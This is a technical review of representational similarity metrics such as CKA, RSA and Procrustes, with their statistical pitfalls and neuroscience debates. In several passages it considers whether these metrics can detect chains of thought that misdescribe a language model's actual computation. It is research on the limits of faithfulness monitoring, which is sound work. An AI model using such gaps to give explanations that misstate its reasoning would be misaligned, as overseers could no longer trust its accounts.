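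If the Procrustes distance between two suitably normalised representations is small, their readouts must agree closely on average, although the distance is not itself an average over readouts. The converse holds only when $K_X$ and $K_Y$ differ along a few dimensions. If the difference is spread over many dimensions, the readouts can agree well on average even when the Procrustes distance is large.

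The average covers every possible way of labelling the inputs, and most of these labellings are meaningless. Whether a question contained a hint is just one of them, so two systems can agree well on average and still disagree about the hint. Harvey and colleagues also derive the agreement for the worst possible target, but this is little help in finding omissions when the data are centred. The value can then never exceed zero, because no readout can recover a target that is the same for every input. Harvey and colleagues suggest choosing the target in advance when there is a specific hypothesis to test. Even then, the comparison shows what a later layer could read from the activations, which may differ from what it does read.

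### When similar representations support the same outputs

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, asked when a match between representations guarantees a match in function. They call two representations $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ functionally similar for an output $Y$ if neither adds any information about $Y$ for someone who already has the other:

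$$I(Y;Z_2\mid Z_1) = I(Y;Z_1\mid Z_2) = 0$$

Replacing $Y$ with the whole input gives their definition of representational similarity. Any output that depends only on the input is a coarser version of that input, so representational similarity guarantees functional similarity. The reverse does not hold, because two systems can keep everything relevant to the output but discard different irrelevant details.

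Information can also be present in a form that a particular readout cannot use. Almudévar and Ortega therefore define similarity relative to a family of readouts, such as all linear maps. Their score is the share of variance in one representation that the best map in the family can reconstruct from the other, calculated in both directions, with the lower value used. Adding maps to the family never lowers the score, and two representations that count as different when only linear maps are allowed can count as identical once nonlinear maps are included.

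They tested this on 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image classifiers. For each pair, they trained a small map from one layer to the other, ran the rest of the second network on the mapped activations, and divided the resulting accuracy by that network's normal accuracy. As the reconstruction score approached 1, the probability that this ratio exceeded 0.95 also approached 1. Many pairs with low reconstruction scores also had ratios above 0.95, so high similarity was sufficient but not necessary for preserving accuracy. In the fully connected networks, CKA and RSA followed one version of the reconstruction score closely, with $R^2$ values of 0.937 and 0.912, while the value for SVCCA was 0.650. The experiments did not include transformers, the architecture behind most language models.

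The formal guarantee requires lossless reconstruction, so a map that recovers 99% of the variance can still miss a feature that carries 1% and determines the answer. "Functional" here refers only to what an ideal readout could predict from each representation, which may differ from what the model's own later layers do with it. If a chain of thought ends by stating the answer, an ideal readout can get the answer from both the chain and the model's activations, even if every earlier step is invented.

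The similarity score also depends on which output is compared. Almudévar and Ortega prove that similarity on a detailed task guarantees similarity on any coarser version of it, but not the reverse. On a set of images with 100 classes, pairs of layers nearly always scored at least as high when the task was to name one of 20 broader groups as when it was to name the exact class. Agreement on a multiple-choice answer is coarser still, and is weak evidence that two systems agree on the steps that led to it.

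### The same function with almost any geometry

A low score is hard to interpret because a network can rearrange its activations drastically without changing its output. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out how much freedom there is in a network with two layers of weights and no nonlinearity:

$$H = XW_1, \qquad \hat{Y} = HW_2$$

The output depends only on the product $W_1W_2$, so replacing $W_1$ with $W_1Q$ and $W_2$ with $Q^{-1}W_2$ leaves the output unchanged for any invertible matrix $Q$. But the inner products in $HH^\top$, which RSA and CKA depend on, generally change unless $Q$ is a rotation or reflection.

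Suppose each input has a colour and a shape, which are independent and each coded as 1 or −1. Networks 1 and 2 both output the colour. Network 1 stores only colour in its hidden layer. Network 2 also stores shape, at ten times the amplitude, but gives it a readout weight of zero. The two networks compute the same function, but their linear CKA is 0.01. Network 3 has the same hidden layer as Network 2 but outputs the shape, so Networks 2 and 3 have a CKA of 1 even though their outputs are unrelated.

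Braun and colleagues divide the networks that fit the training data as well as possible into four overlapping types:

| Solution type | What it minimises among the best-fitting weights | Inner products in the hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| General linear | Nothing further | Nearly arbitrary |
| Least-squares | $\lVert W_1W_2\rVert_F^2$ | Nearly arbitrary |
| Minimum representation-norm | $\lVert XW_1\rVert_F^2 + \lVert W_2\rVert_F^2$ | Unique |
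| Minimum weight-norm | $\lVert W_1\rVert_F^2 + \lVert W_2\rVert_F^2$ | Unique |

Least-squares solutions, such as Network 2, keep the overall map as small as possible but do not restrict how it is split between the two layers. The minimum-norm solutions also limit the size of each part, which rules out a large feature that the network never uses. Their hidden activations can still rotate, but the training data fully determine the inner products between them. These inner products reflect the structure of the task in a minimum representation-norm solution, and a mixture of the task and the input statistics in a minimum weight-norm one.

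Braun and colleagues took random walks through the weights to show how representational geometry can drift, keeping the output on the training data fixed at every step. When the walk involved least-squares solutions, RSA correlations fluctuated unpredictably, whether or not the two networks computed the same function. A linear decoder trained on the starting activations soon stopped working. Between minimum-norm solutions, the RSA correlation stayed constant. But it was imperfect between a minimum representation-norm network and a minimum weight-norm network that computed the same function, because the two constraints generally lead to different geometries. RSA is therefore a reliable measure of shared function when both networks are under the same constraint and that constraint makes the geometry unique.

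A network does not need such a constraint to generalise well or to tolerate noisy inputs, but the constraint matters for tolerating noise in the network's own weights. An unused feature has no effect on the output while its readout weight is exactly zero. Random changes to that weight let the feature affect the output, and larger features have larger effects. Braun and colleagues prove that, with suitably scaled noise, only the minimum representation-norm solutions minimise the expected error. Brains and artificial networks may face pressures of this kind, but that is an extra assumption about how they developed, and the similarity score does not test it.

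Nonlinear networks have similar freedom. Braun and colleagues reshaped a digit classifier's activations for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing any of its predicted labels on the training set. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026), Theiss, Saxe and colleagues analysed networks with one hidden layer and found that a broad class of output-preserving changes reduces to adding, duplicating and rescaling features. With enough hidden units and sufficiently independent input vectors, a network of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through, can keep its exact function and have an RSA correlation arbitrarily close to 1 or −1 with any reference. For eight inputs, 27 units beyond the minimum are enough. Under some further conditions, choosing the smallest weights again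 makes the geometry unique, and each feature then counts in proportion to its contribution to the output.

The final layer of a language model has less freedom, because the model converts it directly into token probabilities. If two models give exactly the same probabilities for every input, their final-layer representations must match up to an invertible linear map, provided that the representations span the whole space. CCA would then score them as identical, but CKA might not. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, proved that the guarantee of a linear match does not hold when the probabilities are very close but not identical. When a model gives almost all the probability to one token, rearranging the vectors for the other tokens can transform the representation while changing only tiny probabilities. They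 also found dissimilar representations in trained image classifiers that performed similarly well.

### Simple features dominate the variance

These proofs establish what networks could do, but training might not produce the awkward cases. To examine what training does produce, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to report two features of 32 binary inputs at once. The easy feature was the value of a single input, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The networks reported both perfectly on new data, and the two features played the same role in the output, since each determined one answer.

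*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the activations just before the output, while the hard one explained only about 5%. This was partly because the networks learned the easy feature first, and teaching them the hard one first narrowed the gap. The hard feature can also be built from several different intermediate features, which spreads its variance over more dimensions. The gap closed when the networks were taught the hard feature first and all the patterns in its four inputs were counted toward its share of the variance.

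The hard feature mattered no less than the easy one, despite its low variance. In the 2024 experiments, Lampinen and colleagues changed the activations along the direction associated with each feature. This flipped the network's answer about that feature without changing the other answer, and the hard feature needed a smaller change. But when they kept only the two largest principal components, the network's answers were still perfect for the easy feature and at chance for the hard one.

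RSA inherits this bias. Two networks that each computed two odd-or-even features looked less similar to each other than to networks that computed only easy features. In the 2025 paper, a network trained on both an easy and a hard feature looked very similar to one trained only on the easy feature and very different from one trained only on the hard feature. The high similarity reflected the easy feature that both networks computed, but it didn't show that one of them computed the hard feature too.

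A comparison between an explanation and a computation could fail in the same way. Lampinen and colleagues also trained transformers to answer questions about simple English sentences. Near the output, the identity of the noun in a given role explained more variance in the transformers' representations than whether the noun was singular or plural, probably because there were more nouns to choose from. If larger language models have a similar bias, an explanation that names the right people and places could score well against the computation while misdescribing how the model combined them. The bias doesn't always favour the same kind of feature, though. Some image networks represented an object's shape more strongly than its colour, even though colour was easier to learn.

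Changing the metric does not clearly solve the problem. RSA results were similar with cosine distance, and giving every direction equal weight would make noise count as much as the hard feature. Lampinen and colleagues add an extreme case, homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with data without decrypting it. Each step corresponds to a step of the ordinary calculation, but no simple readout can find the intermediate values. This is usually too slow to be practical, which suggests that there is pressure towards more readable formats in real networks.

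### Hard tasks and minimal solutions

Separately trained networks often develop similar representations. Simple features might account for much of the similarity, but *Contravariance Theory* proposes a more optimistic explanation, that harder tasks have fewer solutions. The paper distinguishes weak alignment, where an affine map (a linear map plus a constant) turns one network's activations into the other's, from strong alignment, where individual units match except for their scale.

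The central argument uses the kink in a ReLU unit's response, where the unit starts to pass its input through. An affine map can stretch or rotate this kink but can't remove it. If two networks are weakly aligned both before and after a nonlinearity, the kinks that affect later layers must occur in the same places, so the units that produce them must match. At least a fraction $m/d$ of a layer's units must match, where $d$ is the number of units in the layer and $m$ is the smallest number that a network of that architecture can use to solve the task. If solving the task requires at least 700 units in a layer of 1,000, then at least 70% must match.

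A further theorem covers networks whose alignment is known only at the final layer. If every layer is minimal, with no redundant units, alignment at the final layer forces alignment at the earlier ones. This fails for an exceptional set of weights, which random weights would fall into with probability zero. Trained weights are not random, so applying the theorem to them requires assuming that training doesn't favour the exceptions.

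For RSA and CKA, the theory splits the pairwise similarities into a core that reflects the task and a remainder produced by duplicated, rescaled or unused features. The alignment results hold for the core, but the remainder can dominate a raw score, so one has to remove it first. In transformers, matching units occur inside the attention and feed-forward layers. The residual stream, to which each layer adds its output, aligns only up to an affine map, so comparing individual coordinates can miss a real match.

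Theiss and colleagues object that contravariance need not hold when networks have spare capacity. If developers build larger models for harder tasks, the number of ways to implement a solution may not shrink. *Contravariance Theory* replies that a model can have many redundant weights and still use most of the units in each layer, and it cites the continued gains from larger models as a sign that they use their extra capacity. The argument is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. A better test would be to remove units or narrow layers and measure how quickly performance falls.

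An explanation and the computation behind an answer do not meet the theory's assumptions well, even if the theory is right about separately trained networks. The theorems compare networks that solve the same task on the same inputs. An explanation is text and has no layers or units, so the closest comparison is with the activations that a model computes while writing it. Those activations serve a different task, producing text that readers will accept, and readers may accept many explanations of the same answer. The assumption of minimality is doubtful too, because a chain of thought can include steps that contribute nothing, and the activations behind it must also encode grammar and style.

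One harder test, which *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* proposes, is whether an explanation predicts the model's answers to related questions. Far fewer explanations would pass, and those that did would more closely match the function the model computes, but they might still misdescribe the mechanism. For example, a description of carrying the one predicts the model's answer to every sum that the model gets right, even if the model adds in some other way.

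## Why do neuroscientists disagree about what RSA shows?

In a typical study comparing brains with artificial networks, researchers show people or monkeys a set of photographs, run the same photographs through a network trained to name objects, and correlate the two RDMs. In some studies, the network's later layers closely match inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a late stage of the visual pathway. Many researchers then describe the network as a good model of visual cortex. Critics accept the scores but dispute this conclusion.

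In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) give two examples of how researchers have compared networks with the brain. In 2016, Cichy and colleagues found that a network's RDMs matched recordings from human visual cortex, and concluded that the brain's hierarchy of visual representations results from the demands of categorising objects in everyday life. In 2015, Kriegeskorte, one of the inventors of RSA, wrote that object-recognition networks learn internal representations "highly similar" to those in the IT cortex of humans and other primates. Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge that many authors use such phrases only as shorthand for similar geometry, but think the phrases encourage readers to assume that the network and the brain also work in similar ways.

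That assumption is hard to reconcile with the behavioural evidence. In *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic* (2024), the same group point out that deep networks fail to account for the results of most vision experiments in psychology. For example, people recognise objects mainly by shape, while many networks rely heavily on texture.

### The mimic effect

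Suppose one system sorts objects by how shiny they are and another sorts them by overall shape. Light bulbs and glossy balloons are alike in both respects, and dogs differ from them in both. On these objects the two systems produce similar RDMs and a high RSA score, even though they use different features. Dujmović and colleagues call this the mimic effect. It requires a second-order confound, which is a second feature that predicts the category, as an ordinary confound does, and also reproduces the pattern of distances between categories.

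Their first simulation used two systems whose workings they knew exactly, and artificial stimuli with two features each. In one system the similarity of two stimuli $x$ and $y$ depended only on the distance between them, and in the other it depended only on the angle between them as seen from the origin:

$$\kappa_1(x,y)=e^{-\lVert x-y\rVert^2/2\sigma^2},\qquad \kappa_2(x,y)=\frac{x^\top y}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert}$$

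One dataset had 50 stimuli scattered around the point (1, 8) and 50 around (8, 1). The centres of these clusters are 9.9 units apart and form an angle of 76 degrees at the origin, so both systems represented the clusters as different, and their similarities correlated strongly. In another dataset the clusters lay around (1, 1) and (8, 8), which are also 9.9 units apart but lie in the same direction from the origin. The correlation was low for this dataset, although neither system had changed. Dujmović and colleagues call this dependence on the stimuli the modulation effect.

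They then looked for both effects in image classifiers. They trained one network on ordinary photographs from CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten categories such as dogs and ships. They trained others on the same photographs with one pixel altered, whose position revealed the category. These networks classified altered test images perfectly but were near chance on the originals, so they had learned to rely on the pixel. The ordinary network classified the altered and original images equally well.

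In one version, an algorithm chose pixel positions so that the distances between them had a rank correlation of over 0.90 with the distances between categories in the ordinary network. On images with the pixel, the RSA score between the pixel network and the ordinary network was about as high as the score between two ordinary networks. The score was much lower when the distances between pixel positions were unrelated or negatively related to the ordinary network's distances. On images without the pixel, all the scores were low.

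The next experiment compared networks with the IT cortex of two macaques instead of with an ordinary network. The macaques had viewed 3,200 images in eight categories. The clue was now a white patch of 5 by 5 pixels, and the researchers trained the networks that used it from scratch so they could not retain anything from earlier training on photographs. When the patches were suitably placed, a network that relied entirely on them matched macaque cortex as well as a network that had learned to recognise the objects.

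In both experiments, the researchers fitted the confound to the target, and such a fit is unlikely to arise by accident. They could put the eight patches anywhere and had only 28 distances between categories to match. In a final experiment, they therefore placed the pixels without using the brain data. The images came from a 2008 comparison of human and monkey IT cortex, and their six categories form a hierarchy, with animate things separate from inanimate ones and faces separate from bodies. The researchers positioned the pixels by hand to follow this hierarchy. In one arrangement, for instance, the pixels for inanimate objects were near the top of the image and those for people and animals were near the bottom. Averaged over five such arrangements, the pixel networks matched human IT cortex as well as the ordinary network did. Random positions gave significantly lower scores.

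Natural features could have the same effect. Dogs and cats resemble each other more than either resembles an aeroplane in shape, colour and texture, so a system that used any one of these features would tend to reproduce the hierarchy. Sets of questions for language models often have a similar structure. Suppose a model's activations separate geography questions from arithmetic questions, and the representation of its explanations records only their length. If the arithmetic explanations are always shorter, both RDMs will show low dissimilarities within each subject and high ones between subjects. The RSA score will be high even though the representation of the explanations contains none of their reasoning.

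Dujmović and colleagues conclude that inferring a shared mechanism from a high score is an error that is "not just possible but also probable". Their experiments show that the error is possible, but it is less clear that it is probable, because a pixel that perfectly predicts the category is an extreme confound. Finding a pixel is also much easier than recognising an object, and *Contravariance Theory* would predict that a harder task has fewer alternative solutions. Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that confounds explain any published match between a network and a brain. To test this, researchers would have to remove suspect features from the images and see whether the match remains, which is difficult with photographs because they contain so many features. The standard statistical remedies don't solve this problem. Regressing out a confound requires knowing what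 it is, and testing on held-out images doesn't help if they contain the same confound.

### Rival models and the noise ceiling

The developers of RSA recommend a more limited use of the scores. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (Schütt, Kriegeskorte and colleagues, 2023) treats RSA as a way to choose between models. Each model predicts an RDM for the brain region, and the researcher tests which prediction is most accurate. The paper warns against treating a significant score as support for a particular model, which it calls the single-model-significance fallacy. RDM correlations tend to be positive even between very different representations, because stimuli that are physically very similar tend to have similar representations in all of them. A score above zero therefore shows little more than that both systems carry some information about the stimuli.

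They tested whether their methods could identify which layer of AlexNet, an image classifier, had been used to simulate a set of brain scans. With the version that allows for variation in both subjects and stimuli, a wrong layer significantly outperformed the right one in only 0.3% of cases. But the right layer was always among the candidates in this test, and analyses that ignored how a scanner averages the activity of nearby cells systematically selected the wrong layer.

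Comparing rival networks changes what a researcher would conclude from the macaque experiment. If the researcher includes both the patch network and the ordinary network, they tie, and the researcher should conclude that these images can't distinguish them. But the researcher has to think of including the patch network. Otherwise, the ordinary network could beat every other candidate while using different features from the brain.

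Researchers also need to know how high a score could possibly be, because noisy recordings and differences between people keep even a perfect model below 1. The noise ceiling is an estimate of the score that the true model would get. If $D_s$ is the RDM of subject $s$, $r$ is the correlation between two RDMs and there are $N$ subjects, the ceiling lies between two bounds:

$$\text{upper}=\max_D \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s} r(D, D_s),\qquad \text{lower}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{s} r(\hat D_{-s}, D_s)$$

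The upper bound is the score of the single RDM that best fits all the subjects, because no model can score higher. For the lower bound, the researcher takes each subject $s$ in turn, finds the RDM $\hat D_{-s}$ that best fits everyone else, tests it on subject $s$, and averages the scores. If, for example, ten subjects' RDMs all correlated with one another at 0.25, the bounds would be 0.43 and 0.57. A model that scored 0.45 could not be ruled out as the true model from these data, even though 0.45 looks mediocre on a scale that ends at 1.

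Comparing a model's score with the noise ceiling keeps a good model from being rejected just because the data are noisy. It doesn't rule out the mimic effect, because a system that reproduces the right geometry by the wrong means can also reach the ceiling. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the best-placed pixels gave scores close to the ceiling.

### Sampling and choosing stimuli

The modulation effect also appears in brain data. According to *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis*, an earlier version of the critique, correlations between human visual cortex and deep networks range from zero to nearly the noise ceiling, depending on the images.

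Schütt and colleagues treat part of this variation as a sampling problem. They simulated two models that were equally accurate over 1,000 stimuli, then compared them on a smaller sample of those stimuli. Tests that allowed only for differences between subjects often found one model to be better. The false positive rate should have been 5%, but it grew with the number of subjects and reached 60% with 40 subjects. Adding subjects gives a more precise estimate of how the models compare on the chosen stimuli, so a difference that exists only in that sample becomes significant.

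Their solution is to resample the stimuli as well as the subjects, with replacement, and measure how much the scores vary. Resampling both at once counts the measurement noise three times. They correct for this by combining three variances, which for large samples gives

$$V = 2V_{\text{subjects}} + 2V_{\text{stimuli}} - V_{\text{both}}$$

The first two variance estimates come from resampling subjects alone and stimuli alone, and each includes the noise once. Subtracting the third leaves subject variance, stimulus variance and noise, each counted once. In simulations, the estimate was accurate with at least 20 subjects and 40 stimuli.

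Resampling accounts for chance variation in the choice of stimuli, but not for a confound shared by the whole population of stimuli. If the animate images all differ from the inanimate ones in texture as well as shape, every sample of them will too. The results also apply only to stimuli like those in the experiment. Van den Bosch, Golan and colleagues (2025) say in *A Python Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* that researchers should always report the type of generalisation they tested. Sometimes no generalisation is necessary because a study can test every case of interest, as when it examines how the brain represents movements of the five fingers.

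Deliberately chosen stimuli can reveal a confound that random sampling would miss. In 2020, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte introduced "controversial stimuli", for which rival models make different predictions. In the simulation with two known systems, the clusters around (1, 1) and (8, 8) are such stimuli, because only they distinguish a system based on distance from one based on angle. To separate shape from texture, an experimenter could use pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. As with model comparison, someone must first have thought of the alternative.

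### Symmetries and equivalent codes

Stimuli can also produce a low score between systems that do the same job equally well. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, studied stimuli with a symmetry, such as directions on a circle, where no direction is special. Their simplest example has four neurons that encode a direction $x$. Neuron $i$ prefers the direction $\theta_i$ and responds with

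$$h_i(x)=\max\big(0,\ \cos(x-\theta_i)\big),\qquad \theta_i = 90^\circ (i-1)+\varphi$$

The neurons' preferred directions are 90 degrees apart, and the offset $\varphi$ rotates them all together. A linear readout can recover the direction perfectly at any offset by subtracting the responses of opposite neurons and rotating the result. But the offset changes how similar the responses to different stimuli are. When $\varphi = 0$, the directions 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees each activate a single neuron, and no two of them share an active neuron. When $\varphi = 45^\circ$, each activates two neurons, and neighbouring directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5. The linear CKA between these two equally decodable codes is 0.816 on the four stimuli.

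Braun and colleagues changed the geometry by allowing almost any rearrangement of the hidden layer, whereas here we only turn every neuron's preferred direction by the same amount. CKA would stay at 1 if this rotated the activations, but it doesn't rotate them, because each neuron's response is cut off at zero.

Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth found the same effect in trained networks. They trained 1,000 autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input, on 180 rotated copies of one handwritten Japanese character. Among networks with 15 active neurons, the CKA between two networks fell steadily as the difference between their offsets grew (correlation −0.91). A network's offset was almost unrelated to how well it reproduced the images (correlation 0.03).

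The effect is smaller in larger populations. With $n$ broadly tuned neurons, where $n$ is a multiple of four, the similarity of two stimuli can vary by up to $\frac{2}{n}\tan\frac{\pi}{n}$. This range shrinks from 0.5 with four neurons to about 0.025 with 16. But training can reduce the number of neurons that matter. In one experiment, a penalty on activity silenced all but four of 15 neurons. The codes are equivalent only for tasks that treat all directions alike, so the result would not apply if, for example, the network had to detect whether a character was upright. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth do not consider the sensitivity to offsets a flaw in every case, since some researchers want to know whether each neuron encodes a single direction or a mixture.

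### From geometry to mechanism

A related argument in the philosophy of science is that RSA underdetermines mechanism, meaning that different mechanisms can produce the same score. On a widely held view, a model explains a mechanism only if its parts and the dependencies between them correspond to the parts and causal relations of the real system. RSA can't establish this correspondence by itself, because measures of dissimilarity differ in which properties of the activity they include. For example, Euclidean distance includes the overall level of activity, while correlation distance disregards it. Correlation distance therefore leaves out part of the mechanism if later brain areas use the overall level to tell animals from objects, and Euclidean distance includes something irrelevant if they don't.

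The choice of distance measure affected the result of a 2014 study by Ramírez and colleagues, who scanned a face-selective region of the brain while people viewed faces turned to five different angles. They compared two hypotheses about the neurons there, drawn from competing theories of how people recognise faces. Either each neuron prefers a single view, or it responds alike to mirror-image views, such as faces turned 45 degrees to the left and to the right. The single-view hypothesis fitted the data better with correlation distance, but the data could not distinguish the two hypotheses with Euclidean distance.

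Defenders of RSA have a principled reason to prefer some measures. Van den Bosch and colleagues recommend distances that account for noise, because these better reflect how well a later brain area could tell two stimuli apart. They also advise choosing the combination of measures with the most statistical power to distinguish models. That choice depends on whether the models predict the ratios between distances or only their order, whether the errors are independent and equally large for all stimuli, and whether the experiment repeated each stimulus. This advice is sensible for comparing models, but it doesn't answer the philosophical objection, because a measure can reliably separate models by a property that the brain never uses. One could test a measure's relevance by checking whether networks it rates as similar make similar mistakes. Altering neural activity and observing the effect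 on behaviour would be a stronger test.

Interpreting a match also requires assumptions about how processing unfolds over time. *Challenges for using Representational Similarity Analysis to Infer Cognitive Processes* compares three toy models of word reading. In the first, each stage finishes before the next begins. In the second, stages pass on partial results, and in the third, later stages also influence earlier ones. Functional MRI is too slow to separate these stages, and at its time resolution only the first model gave a straightforward match between similar activity and a particular level of representation. A researcher who uses RSA to locate a stage of reading therefore has to assume how the stages interact, which is itself part of explaining how reading works.

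### Reorganising the neurons

Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, changed how a network's neurons were organised and checked whether the usual metrics registered the change. They trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and added a second training loss that sorted the hidden neurons into groups. For each neuron $i$, let $z_i$ be its normalised profile of activity across a batch of images, and let $P(i)$ be the other neurons that respond most to the same digit. The added loss is the average, over all neurons that have such partners, of

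$$\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p\in P(i)} -\log\frac{\exp(z_i\cdot z_p/\tau)}{\sum_{j\neq i}\exp(z_i\cdot z_j/\tau)}$$

with $\tau = 0.07$. It is low when a neuron's profile resembles those of its own group more than those of other neurons. The main comparison was between ordinary networks and networks trained with a weight of 10 on this loss, with 20 random seeds for each. Accuracy was about 98.5% in both cases.

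| Measure | Ordinary networks | Clustered networks | Significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 | No |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 | No |
| Procrustes $R^2$ | 0.950 | 0.941 | No |
| Gromov-Wasserstein similarity over neurons | 0.958 | 0.502 | Yes |
| Overlap of attributions between digits | 0.463 | 0.407 | Yes |
| Accuracy on heavily blurred images | 31.8% | 28.2% | Yes |

The first four rows give similarity to the ordinary networks. RSA, CKA and Procrustes treat each image as a point and compare how the images are arranged. The Gromov-Wasserstein score treats each neuron as a point, positioned by its responses, and compares the shapes of the two clouds of neurons. The attributions use gradients and activations to estimate how much each neuron contributes to recognising each digit. They overlapped less in the clustered networks, which suggests more specialised pathways. Neurons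 that preferred the same digit were also more strongly connected to one another.

The fall in Gromov-Wasserstein similarity is expected because the added loss clusters the neurons and this score is sensitive to clustering. The changes in attribution and in accuracy on blurred images are better evidence that the networks work differently. But attribution is not an intervention, and Bertram and colleagues do not claim that their method identifies causal circuits. More importantly, RSA and CKA stayed almost exactly the same. A researcher who had only those scores and the networks' accuracy would have had no reason to suspect a difference.

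Bertram and colleagues found similar insensitivity in recordings from the mouse retina and visual cortex. Well-chosen samples of 5% of the neurons nearly reproduced the full population's scores, and RSA and CKA remained high even for random samples. It also usually made little difference whether a sample came from a few groups of similar neurons or was spread across the population. One exception was a nearest-neighbour classifier, whose score fell from 0.80 to 0.20 on one dataset when the sample came from a few groups.

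Supporters of RSA, such as Schütt and colleagues, want it to ignore the roles of individual neurons so that they can compare a brain with a network. Bertram and colleagues do not dispute its value for that purpose. They write that their results "do not invalidate" metrics like RSA but limit the claims these metrics can support, and they recommend also measuring how the neurons are organised.

### What both sides accept

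Dujmović and colleagues say that their results are "not an indictment of RSA per se". They ask researchers to state that a score concerns representational geometry and to avoid general claims of similarity. Van den Bosch and colleagues note that RSA can compare two sets of activity even if neither system represents the stimuli in a meaningful way. They say that representing something implies that the activity is used in a computation, or at least carries information about the stimuli.

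Both sides also want researchers to test competing explanations, and Dujmović and colleagues recommend the controversial stimuli that Kriegeskorte helped to develop. But the two sides disagree about natural photographs. The critics think researchers must manipulate the images to remove confounds before using RSA to judge how closely networks resemble people. The developers designed their statistical methods partly for large collections of brain responses to natural images, and they rely on comparing models to make progress.

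Dujmović and colleagues have fewer objections to RSA when the target RDM comes from an explicit hypothesis, for instance that differences in brightness drive the responses. A match then supports a specific claim. They consider inference much harder when the target RDM comes from a complex system responding to complex stimuli, because many different features could produce the same distances. Comparisons between a language model's explanations and its activations usually have this problem, since researchers rarely specify in advance which distances a faithful explanation should produce.

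## What raises a score when nothing is shared?

The mimic effect requires two systems that both distinguish the same categories. But a similarity score can be high even when two systems have nothing in common, because the researcher measured many units on few inputs. The inputs, their order, or a single unusual item can also inflate the score. Chains of thought are prone to all of these artefacts because a chain has few sentences, each sentence has thousands of activations, and neighbouring sentences tend to be alike.

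### Few inputs and many units

Suppose $X$ and $Y$ each have $n$ inputs and $d$ units, and every entry is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution. The systems are unrelated, so their similarity should be 0. Linear CKA compares the inner products $K = XX^\top$ and $L = YY^\top$. Each diagonal entry is the squared length of a vector and averages $d$. The other entries average 0, with a variance of $d$. Before centring, this gives

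$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{tr}(KL)\big] = nd^2, \qquad \mathbb{E}\lVert K\rVert_F^2 = n(d^2+2d) + n(n-1)d = nd(n+d+1)$$

Dividing the first by the second gives $d/(n+d+1)$. Centring removes one degree of freedom from the inputs, which replaces $n$ with $n-1$, so

$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{d}{n+d}$$

This is approximate because the average of a ratio is not exactly the ratio of the averages. With 4,096 units, a common width for a language model's layers, two unrelated systems score 0.80 on 1,024 inputs and about 0.95 on 200. On the eight sentences of a short chain of thought they score 0.998, so a detector based on 1 − CKA would give a discrepancy of 0.002.

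The scores are high because long random vectors are nearly perpendicular. In both systems, each input is similar to itself and to almost nothing else, and this match raises CKA. Pearson RSA excludes the diagonal of the similarity matrix, where each input is compared with itself, so it would average about 0 here.

Real activations inflate CKA less, because most of their variance lies in far fewer than $d$ directions. The participation ratio estimates the effective number of directions from the variances $\lambda_i$ along the principal components:

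$$\gamma = \frac{\big(\sum_i \lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Repeating the calculation with unequal variances gives $\gamma/(n+\gamma)$ when both systems have the same $\gamma$. If $\gamma = 50$, unrelated systems score 0.20 on 200 inputs and 0.86 on eight.

### Debiased CKA

The usual correction removes the diagonal. If $R_i$ is the sum of row $i$ of $K$ without its diagonal entry, and $T$ is the sum of all the $R_i$, the corrected entries for $i \neq j$ are

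$$\tilde K_{ij} = K_{ij} - \frac{R_i + R_j}{n-2} + \frac{T}{(n-1)(n-2)}$$

and the diagonal stays at zero. Debiased CKA is the cosine between $\tilde K$ and the matching $\tilde L$. It needs at least four inputs and can be negative.

In *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) tested the correction on brain scans of people viewing 720 images. They compared the scans with two image classifiers, first with each brain response paired with the correct image and then with the pairs shuffled. Ordinary CKA was only slightly higher for the correct pairing than for the shuffled one. Debiased CKA was about zero after shuffling and slightly positive for the correct pairing in early visual areas. With magnetic recordings of brain activity, debiased CKA was about zero even for the correct pairing, although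 ordinary CKA still suggested a match.

For a single chain of thought, debiasing removes the inflation but leaves a lot of noise. With eight sentences, $\tilde K$ has only 20 entries that can vary independently. If two unrelated systems have very wide, random activations, their debiased CKA averages 0 with a standard deviation of about 0.22, and about one pair in twenty scores above 0.37. By comparison, *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that most versions of CKA needed about 10,000 images to give stable comparisons between vision models.

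Debiased CKA can also be too low. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, showed that this happens when researchers record only some of the units, as they do in brains. If they record $Q_a$ units from one system and $Q_b$ from the other, the expected score is approximately

$$\frac{\mathrm{CKA}}{\sqrt{\Big(1+\frac{\gamma_a-1}{Q_a}\Big)\Big(1+\frac{\gamma_b-1}{Q_b}\Big)}}$$

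Two perfectly aligned systems with 300 effective dimensions would score only 0.40 if researchers sampled 200 units from each. Murphy and colleagues' tests on random matrices could not reveal this underestimate, because a true score of zero stays at zero. Chun and colleagues correct it by also leaving out the terms that pair a unit with itself. Their estimator scored close to 1 on two separate sets of electrodes in the same region of a monkey's brain, where the true score should be 1, while the older estimators scored well below 1.

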